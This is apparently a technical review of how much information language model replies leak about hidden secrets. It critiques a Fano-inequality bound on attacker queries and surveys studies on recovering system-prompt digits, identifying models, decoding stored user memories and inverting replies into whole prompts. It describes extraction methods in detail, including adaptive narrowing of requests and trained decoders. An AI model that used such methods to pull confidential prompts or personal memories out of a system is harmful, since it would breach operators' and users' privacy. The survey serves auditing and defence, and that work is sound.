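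The claim of a matching strategy fails when the target is continuous. For example, the greeting rate is a hidden number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One reply, scored as greeting or no greeting, leaks 0.28 bits about it. According to the paper's appendix, an observer can locate such a number to within 1% of its range, with an error probability of at most 1%, after about log2 100 / 0.28 = 24 responses plus a constant. But 24 replies give only 25 possible counts of greetings, so the observer can make at most 25 different estimates. Each estimate is close enough for a range of rates 0.02 wide, so together they cover at most half of the possible rates. Adding a constant doesn't fix this, because the number of responses needed grows with the square of the precision rather than its logarithm.

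### Where the proof goes wrong

The main error is in the use of Fano's inequality. For a fair bit, and for now setting adaptive queries aside, the inequality gives

N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε)

The right-hand side of the inequality can't exceed one bit. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that h(ε) is smaller than log2 (1/ε), but they then conclude that N × I ≥ log2 (1/ε). Because h(ε) is subtracted in the inequality, replacing it with something larger only weakens the result. The replacement gives N × I ≥ 1 − log2 (1/ε), which is useless because the right-hand side is negative for any error below 50%. In the noiseless case, their conclusion would require an observer to collect ten bits about a one-bit variable.

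Those ten bits look possible only if leaks add up without limit, as they do under the paper's mistaken equality for repeated responses. The lower limit that Kaneko and Baldwin derive from that equality for a target with K equally likely values,

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log2 K − 1] / I

survives the correction for queries fixed in advance. For a random four-digit number and an error of 1%, it requires 12.2/I queries. The paper then simplifies it to log2 (1/ε)/I, which requires only 6.6/I. So for a large secret and a moderate error the simple formula is true, though it gives away nearly half of what the better one guarantees. For this secret the justification runs out once ε falls below about 0.02%.

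For adaptive attackers, the proof also relies on a cap on the information leaked per query. This cap is based on the attacker's initial beliefs, and later responses can exceed it. In the code-and-text example, the cap is 1 bit per query. Even with Fano's inequality applied properly, the argument would imply that at least 108 queries are needed for an error of 1%, but an adaptive observer learns everything in eleven.

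It is also unclear whether T is a fixed hidden variable. The preprint by Kaneko and Baldwin assumes a new target for every query. The published version drops that assumption but still defines T as something computed from the model's reply, such as whether the attack succeeded. Its proofs, however, treat T as one fixed value.

### What survives for weak leaks

The formula comes close to a true statement when X is a fair bit and each response leaks very little. Let P and Q be the response distributions for the two values, d(y) = P(y) − Q(y) their difference, and M(y) their average. If the differences are small compared with M, then both the mutual information and the Chernoff information are approximately

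(1/8) Σ d(y)² / M(y) nats

For mutual information, this expression comes from expanding the relative entropy of P and Q from their average. For Chernoff information, the overlap √(P(y)Q(y)) is about M(y) − d(y)²/(8M(y)), and summing over y and taking the negative logarithm gives the same expression. In the running example, the expression equals 0.0289 bits, while the exact mutual information is 0.0290 bits and the exact Chernoff information is 0.0294 bits.

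The error falls at the Chernoff rate, so for weak leaks the number of responses does grow like log(1/ε)/I. Pensia and colleagues state a finite-sample version. For a fair bit, the number needed is log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to constant factors. The Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ √(P(y)Q(y)), is another measure of how little two distributions overlap, and it matches Chernoff information up to constants. Those constants matter in practice, since at an error of 1% in the running example, log2(1/ε)/I is 1.7 times the number of responses the majority vote needs. The ratio shrinks as the error gets smaller, but the formula never becomes a lower limit on the number needed here, because the mutual information is slightly below the Chernoff information.

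The two measures diverge as the leak gets stronger. If each response matches X with probability 0.9, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the Chernoff information is 0.74 bits. At 0.99, they are 0.92 and 2.33 bits. Without noise, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit and Chernoff information is infinite, so one response is enough to determine X.

The assumption that the hidden bit is fair matters as much as the assumption that the leak is weak. Pensia and colleagues give a family of examples that applies to an auditor looking for a rare trait. Suppose one model in a thousand has the trait, and the auditor wants to be wrong at most once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the error from always answering "no trait". If models with the trait use an odd phrase in 1% of their replies and other models never use it, a single appearance proves the trait, and 230 replies are enough. If instead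 only models without the trait use the phrase, at the same rate, the auditor has to infer the trait from the phrase's absence, against odds of 999 to 1, and needs 917 replies.

Chernoff information is the same in both cases, so it would give an estimate of 917 replies for each. Fano's inequality, combined with the sum bound, gives minimums of 100 and 685, which are too low but reflect the difference between the cases. Pensia and colleagues prove that the initial uncertainty divided by I gives the right number, up to constants, when the observer wants to cut the initial error by a constant factor. For much smaller errors, the minimum from Fano's inequality is too low, as it was for the fair bit. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, which is meant to hold for any prior, requires about 133,000 replies in the first case and 916,000 in the second.

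There is also no sudden change when a system begins to leak. If nothing leaks about a fair bit, the error stays at 50% after any number of queries. If anything leaks, the number of responses needed grows like log(1/ε), with a multiplier that is large when the leak is small. Kaneko and Baldwin instead describe a transition in which the number needed is roughly 1/ε with almost no leakage and drops to log(1/ε) once a small, fixed amount leaks.

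### What the measured slopes support

The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and their main finding may well hold. Across seven models and three kinds of attack, attackers who used a more informative signal needed fewer queries, roughly in inverse proportion to the estimated leakage. This is useful to a provider deciding whether to show logits or reasoning.

A slope of −1 is compatible with N = c/I for any constant c, so it can't show that c equals log2 (1/ε) or that no attacker could do better. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack fell below their line. The majority vote in the running example would fall well below it, so the attacks they tested may not have been the best possible.

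The measured quantity also differs from what a persistent observer accumulates. In all three tasks, the estimators measured information about whether each attack succeeded, a yes-or-no label that can carry at most one bit. Even in the system-prompt task, I(Z;T) was not the number of bits a reply revealed about the prompt.

This inverse relation could appear without any accumulation. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and success is visible in the reply. The signal then determines the label, so I(Z;T) = h(p), and the number of attempts needed is proportional to −1/log2 (1 − p). As p rises from 0.1% to 3%, I(Z;T) rises and the number of attempts falls, with a slope of about −1.2. The fitted slopes are closer to −1, so this isn't a full explanation, but it does mean that a slope near −1 is weak evidence that attackers were combining clues about one fixed secret.

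The paper acknowledges that the non-adaptive attacks ignored the logits. Their slopes are flat because adding logits could raise the estimated leakage but could not reduce the number of queries.

For a provider, the bigger concern is that the leakage estimates are lower limits on I. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests treating N × I as a limit on an attacker's progress and setting rate limits to match. The article describes the estimates as conservative but approximate. But a provider needs an upper limit on I to guarantee a minimum number of queries. If the true leakage is twice the estimate, the calculated minimum is twice as high as it should be.

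The formula would mislead a provider even with perfect estimates. In the running example, a provider that allowed 200 queries would calculate that an observer must still be wrong at least 1.8% of the time, but the majority vote would be wrong only 0.2% of the time.

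## Measuring accumulated leakage in language models

The running example has known probabilities, so an auditor can calculate its leakage exactly. For a language model, the auditor has to estimate the leakage from responses. The best method depends on whether the auditor can see the model's token probabilities or only the finished text.

### Scoring a list of candidates

With token probabilities and a finite list of candidate secrets, the auditor can proceed as follows:

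1. Draw a secret x from the list, put it in the prompt and collect n responses.
2. For every candidate on the list, put that candidate in the prompt instead and compute how probable each of the n responses would have been. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Multiply these probabilities over the n responses, then multiply by the candidate's prior probability. Dividing by the total over all candidates gives the posterior, the probability an ideal observer would now assign to each one.
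4. Record log2 [P(x|y1,…,yn) / P(x)] for the secret that was actually in the prompt.
5. Repeat with newly drawn secrets and average the results.

The average log ratio converges to I(X;Y1,…,Yn). If the auditor records the log ratio after every response, they can use the same runs to estimate the accumulated leakage at each number of responses from 1 to n.

Suppose X is 1 in the running example and the first four responses are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their joint probability is 0.0864 if X is 1 and 0.0384 if X is 0. The posterior probability of 1 is therefore 0.69, and the log ratio is 0.47 bits. If X had been 0, the same responses would have given a log ratio of −0.70 bits. Over many runs, the log ratio averages 0.11 bits, which is the leakage of four responses.

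The auditor can get a steadier estimate by averaging the posterior entropy over runs and subtracting that average from H(X). For one response in the running example, the log ratio is either 0.263 or −0.322 bits, and the auditor needs nearly 10,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true leak. The posterior entropy is 0.971 bits for either response, so a single run gives the exact leak.

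However, this second method is reliable only if the probabilities are correct. An auditor who mistook the 60/40 coin for a 90/10 coin would calculate a posterior entropy of 0.47 bits after one response and report a leak of 0.53 bits, 18 times the true figure. With the same mistake, the log ratio would average −0.42 bits. Wrong probabilities can only lower the log ratio's expected value, so that value is still a lower limit on the leakage.

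Probabilities can be wrong if the provider samples at a different temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. They can also be wrong if the model writes hidden reasoning before it replies, because the probability of a reply is then a sum over every reasoning text that could have come before it.

A subtler error is to average too early over an unknown part of the internal state. The auditor has to multiply the response probabilities together for each possible value of the unknown part, then average over those values. In the two-bit example, averaging over Z first keeps the estimated leakage at zero however many responses the auditor collects, while multiplying first gives the correct 0.5 bits after two responses.

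The method also requires a lot of computation when the secret has many possible values. Scoring a thousand responses against all 10,000 four-digit numbers takes ten million evaluations. A random shortlist of 100 numbers would require fewer, but an experiment that draws its secrets from such a list can never show more than 6.6 bits of leakage.

### One secret over 4,096 tokens

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied the posterior-entropy method to a system designed to leak little. They fine-tuned 128 versions of the early language model GPT-2-small on overlapping parts of a private text collection. The hidden variable is which version is the real one, and it stays the same for a whole session. For each token, all 128 versions vote, and the software adds noise to the real version's vote and publishes the token with the highest resulting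 score.

The software also tracks the posterior of an ideal observer who has seen everything so far, and sets the noise so that the next token leaks at most a fixed amount of information to that observer. These per-token limits can therefore be added up even though each token depends on the earlier ones. The table gives the results for 100 sessions at a limit of about 0.00002 bits per token, converted from nats to bits.

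| Tokens | Sum of the limits | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0014 | 0.00026 |
| 1,024 | 0.023 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Leakage grew almost in proportion to the number of tokens, as expected for a leak this small. After 4,096 tokens, the observer had learned about 0.2% of the 7 bits available.

The measured leakage is still only about 17% of the sum, probably because the accounting assigns the same amount to every token, even though tokens on which all 128 versions agree reveal nothing. In separate tests, the versions disagreed on 16% to 17% of tokens, which would explain the gap. The measurement covers the software's internal record, so the published text leaks at most this much.

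A direct attack, guessing the most probable version after 4,096 tokens, would have shown very little. It succeeded in 3 of the 100 sessions, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. Averaging log ratios would also have failed at the strictest limit tested. Total leakage there was about 0.00006 bits, and by a rough calculation, the standard error from 100 sessions would have been about 20 times as large.

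### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but an auditor can estimate the probabilities of very short answers by counting how often each one appears in repeated samples. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) did this for a hidden variable in the weights, namely which of 94 models is answering. Each model gave eight one-word answers to each of 96 questions, such as "Name a sound". Six answers to each question formed the model's profile, and the other two were test data.

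Parikh identifies an unknown model by multiplying the estimated probabilities of the model's answers under each profile and picking the model whose profile gives the highest product. The method adds 0.1 to every count because an answer missing from the true model's profile would otherwise have an estimated probability of zero, which would rule out that model regardless of later answers.

Several experiments track leakage over repeated queries. Li and colleagues compared 1 query with 16 for their synthetic firms, and Kaneko and Baldwin counted queries until an attack succeeded. Parikh gives a fuller curve. The last column of the table gives the least leakage that would allow the observed accuracy, out of a possible 6.55 bits. It is calculated using Fano's inequality and does not come from Parikh's paper.

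| Answers | Correct model | Minimum leakage, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 54.5% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 78.2% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 92.5% | 5.7 |
| 96 | 98.4% | 6.3 |

The error falls more slowly as answers accumulate, halving about every 13 answers between 20 and 40 answers and about every 25 between 40 and 96. This slowdown is expected when the most similar values of the hidden variable take the most answers to tell apart. With all 96 answers, the method's only mistakes were between models in the same family.

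Accuracy depended heavily on the decoder. With forty answers to a slightly smaller set of questions, multiplying probabilities identified 92% of models, counting how often the answers matched each model's most common answers identified 76%, and comparing overall answer distributions identified 65%. Using only the last method would have greatly underestimated how much forty answers reveal.

Repeating a question was nearly as useful as asking a new one. Twenty questions asked twice gave 90.7%, compared with 92.5% for forty asked once.

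The test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could inflate the accuracy, but 14 models tested on a later day were identified 98% of the time from 31 questions asked twice. Adding a system prompt that told the model its name was Ava lowered this to 86%. The profiles were built without that prompt, so the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong for every answer. Asking each question four times instead of twice raised accuracy with the prompt to 91%.

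### Training a decoder on text

Counting doesn't work for longer replies, because the same text almost never appears twice. An auditor can instead train a decoder, a model that reads the replies y and assigns a probability Q(x|y) to each possible secret x. The training data are easy to make, since the auditor can put any secret in a prompt and collect the replies.

The decoder's cross-entropy is its average value of −log2 Q(x|y) for the true secret, measured on test examples that played no part in training. It equals H(X|Y) plus the average relative entropy from the true posterior to the decoder's probabilities. That second quantity can't be negative, so

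I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy

Here Y can be one response or a collection of responses. A better decoder raises the estimate toward the true leakage, but the estimate can exceed it only through sampling error.

The inequality gives no upper limit on leakage. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) and *Variational Secret Common Randomness Extraction* (2025) design systems to leak as little as possible, so each adds a separate upper bound.

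### Recovering digits from harmless requests

Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on responses from eight commercial models. Each system prompt contained a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and an instruction to keep it private. The main tests used 18 kinds of harmless request, such as asking for 20 random numbers, a recipe with measurements or a trivia quiz. For each model and number length, they drew 1,000 secret numbers and collected ten responses per secret and request. They held out a tenth of the secrets for testing.

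With one-digit secrets, the best decoder was right every time for six of the eight models. With two digits, it recovered the whole secret every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight digits, it got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% from guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked shorter secrets, but the decoder never did better than chance on them with four or more digits.

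For four-digit secrets, the researchers also tried adaptive questioning. The attacker first asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and guesses the secret's first digit from the reply. It then asks for 100 numbers that start with that digit, and continues this way until it has guessed all four digits. This recovered 82% of secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 44% for fixed requests. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it recovered 23%, compared with 44% for fixed requests.

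The comparison on Opus does not isolate the effect of adaptivity, because the adaptive decoder was also trained on 50,000 secrets instead of 1,000 and built on a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Some of the gain may come from the better decoder.

Narrowing the requests should nevertheless help. Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak through suppression, by avoiding the number they were told to protect. Suppose a model avoids only 4071 and otherwise picks four-digit numbers uniformly. A list of 100 picks would omit any other given number 99% of the time, so the absence of 4071 reveals almost nothing. If all 100 picks must start with 40, there are only 100 possibilities, and any given number other than 4071 is missing just 37% of the time. The absence of 4071 then multiplies the odds that it is the secret by 2.7.

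Real models seem to avoid more than the hidden number itself. In the eight-digit tests, the decoder always recovered the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's number, which would be impossible if the model avoided only one number in 100 million.

Two findings support suppression as the cause. When the prompt contained other numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But this correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models, and doesn't explain differences among the leaky ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

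Decoding accuracy also depended on the wording of the instruction to keep the secret. In a test with two-digit secrets, a decoder identified 64% of digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt contained a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it contained little more than an instruction to keep the secret private. The decoder had not been trained on either wording, so its failure on the short version could mean that the model leaked less or that it leaked in a way this decoder couldn't detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

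### How far to trust the highest scores

The headline figures are best cases, since for each model and secret length Fairoze and colleagues report the request, decoder and number of responses that gave the highest score. If 18 requests each had a true success rate of 40% and were tested on 100 secrets, the highest score among them would average about 49% by chance alone. The 44% reported for four-digit secrets also has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either side.

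The decoder had seen every two-digit value in the main test during training, paired with other responses. This is a fair test for an attacker who can try all 100 values beforehand. In the test of different wordings, which used ten values the decoder had never seen, it got only 43% of digits right on Claude Opus 4.6 under the original order and 70% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those results came from a fixed configuration, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to the unseen values.

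The paper doesn't report how accuracy changes with the number of responses, although the attacker could choose that number. The ten responses collected for each secret would be enough to plot a short curve. The responses also differ greatly in size, and a list of 100 numbers gives the decoder many more chances to notice an omission than a recipe does.

### Perfect recovery with uncertainty left over

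Fairoze and colleagues also report the decoder's cross-entropy, summed over the digits, as a measure of remaining uncertainty. A two-digit secret starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The lowest value reached was 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the attack recovered every test secret from both models, which should leave no uncertainty.

Accuracy depends only on which digit the decoder ranks first, while cross-entropy also depends on how much probability it assigns to the correct digit. Suppose a decoder always gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among the other nine. Its accuracy is 100%, but its cross-entropy is 1 bit per digit, or 2 bits for a two-digit secret. The 2.06 bits for Opus correspond to a typical probability of about 0.49 for each correct digit, and the 0.54 bits for Gemini to about 0.83.

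The difference is largest for Grok 4. The best decoder got 94.5% of the digits right in the two-digit test, which by Fano's inequality leaves less than 1 bit of uncertainty. The lowest cross-entropy was 5.21 bits, which on its own would suggest that the observer had learned very little.

The cross-entropy figures therefore understate leakage. For Opus, they show that the responses leaked at least 4.58 bits. The perfect score gives a better limit, even allowing for the small test. With 100 correct guesses out of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and Fano's inequality then leaves at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty, which implies a leak of at least 6.25 bits. (This ignores the selection of the best configuration, which makes the error rate look lower than it is.)

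An auditor can often correct an underconfident decoder by raising its probabilities to a power greater than one, chosen on separate validation data, and rescaling them to sum to 1. This doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy stays the same.

Adding up the uncertainty in each digit separately can also hide leakage. If the responses show that the secret is either 47 or 74, with equal probability, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left. But each digit on its own is equally likely to be 4 or 7, which is 1 bit per digit, so the sum is 2 bits.

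### Leaks in ordinary text

Most of the leakage in the main tests came from requests for numbers, and stories or conversations revealed almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues also ran a test with 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret. They removed every digit from the replies before decoding, but a decoder based on the meaning of the text still identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder using only the length of the replies identified it 41% of the time. When the researchers retrained the decoders with shuffled secrets, accuracy fell to chance, so the decoders weren't exploiting a flaw in the test.

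Another test measured whether an assistant's writing leaks the personal memories it stores about its user. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine texts, such as an email to a performance review committee, and a decoder predicted from each text whether a particular memory had been in the prompt. The decoder flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that were absent. If a memory is equally likely to be present or absent, this amounts to at least 0.07 bits per text, more than twice the leak of one response in the running example. The test covered only one invented user and did not measure whether several texts together reveal more.

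### From one story to five

In the main test by Holtzman and West, each model wrote one story for each of 15 secret words, then matched words to its own stories, two stories at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Told not to hint at the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
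| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Scores below 50% are also evidence of leakage. When told to avoid all associations with "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A reader looking for patience will pick the other story, but a reader who knows about the instruction can reverse the choice. For GPT-5.4, reversing every answer would give 91% accuracy. An answer with that accuracy gives about 0.57 bits of information about which story goes with the word, more than twice the 0.26 bits at Llama's 79% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's habit of writing about lighthouses is a similar clue.

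Short jokes gave scores close to 50%, and Holtzman and West conclude that they leak nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and a joke about a library for the other four. But without a secret word, it told the library joke all 15 times. The atom joke may therefore reveal that the prompt contains a secret, even if it doesn't help identify the word. However, the prompts without a secret were also worded differently, which could be the cause instead. One joke per word is also too few to tell whether the four exceptions depend on the word or happened by chance.

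Holtzman and West did not vary the number of stories, but a simple calculation illustrates how more stories could help an observer. Suppose the observer collects five pairs of stories written under the same two secret words and picks the correct story in each pair with 79% probability, independently of the other pairs. A majority vote over the five pairs would then be right about 93% of the time.

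The benefit of more pairs depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In the original test of GPT-5.4, the guesser was always right when the word was "entropy" and always wrong when it was "bracket". If such errors depend on the word, the guesser will repeat them on new stories. In the extreme case where it is always right for 79% of words and always wrong for the rest, a vote over five pairs is right 79% of the time, the same as one pair. If it is right 98% of the time for half of the words and 60% for the other half, its average accuracy on one pair is still 79%, but a vote over five pairs is right only 84% of the time.

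The published scores don't show which case applies, because each model's 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories in different combinations. A score of zero for "bracket" may be due to the word or to one unusual story, and telling these apart would require many stories for each word. If the word causes the errors, the observer can learn them in advance and correct for them, so a word that the guesser always gets wrong is as easy to recognise as one it always gets right.

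Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, made a similar calculation for detecting copied system prompts. Their test compares a suspect service's replies with those of the original and with those from an unrelated prompt. It is right on 78.6% of individual queries, and a majority vote over 25 independent queries would be right more than 99.9% of the time. They note that queries on the same subject are somewhat correlated. In 11 of their 128 scenarios the test did no better than chance, though they attribute five of these failures to a data problem. In any scenario where the test is right on less than half of queries, adding queries makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

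### Recovering whole prompts

Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the entire prompt. They usually measure success by how closely the reconstruction resembles the original, and this similarity can't easily be converted into bits.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a hidden prompt from 64 replies to it. For Llama 2 Chat, the decoder reproduced 21% of test prompts exactly. Using more replies helped up to 64 but hardly at all after that. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping words and phrases, the reconstructions rose only from 56.8 with 64 replies to 57.7 with 256.

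That levelling off may come from the decoder, which was trained on only 64 replies at a time. A later result suggests that more information about the prompts could be recovered. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir et al., 2025) describes a method that recovered 51% of prompts exactly, using the same model and prompt collection. Its decoder uses the model's probabilities for every possible next token at each step of a single reply. Unlimited sampled replies would eventually reveal the same probabilities, so in principle the text contains this information too.

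Seeing the probabilities greatly reduces the number of samples an observer needs. In the running example, an observer who could see that the probability of a 1 is 0.6 would know that X is 1, while one who sees only sampled bits needs 131 of them to be 99% sure.

Nazir and colleagues varied the length of the reply instead of the number of replies. The model used greedy decoding, so only a longer reply could add information. A decoder trained on 16 tokens did better when given 32. The gain was 5 to 27 percentage points, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed results, the share of prompts recovered exactly rose by 0.2 to 33 points, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Longer replies probably help because some words in a prompt affect the reply only after several tokens. These gains also level off eventually.

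System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary user prompts, and Nazir and colleagues suggest this is because training discourages models from repeating them. The outputs were also collected differently. In the system-prompt tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 64 outputs came from four requests for 16 items each. Items in the same reply are not independent given the prompt, so 64 separate replies could reveal more or less than these 64 items.

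Newer decoders work from fewer replies. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, used eight per system prompt, and *PTP* (2026) needs only one. The number of replies an attack needs depends heavily on its decoder, so an operator can't treat the number from a published attack as safe to release.
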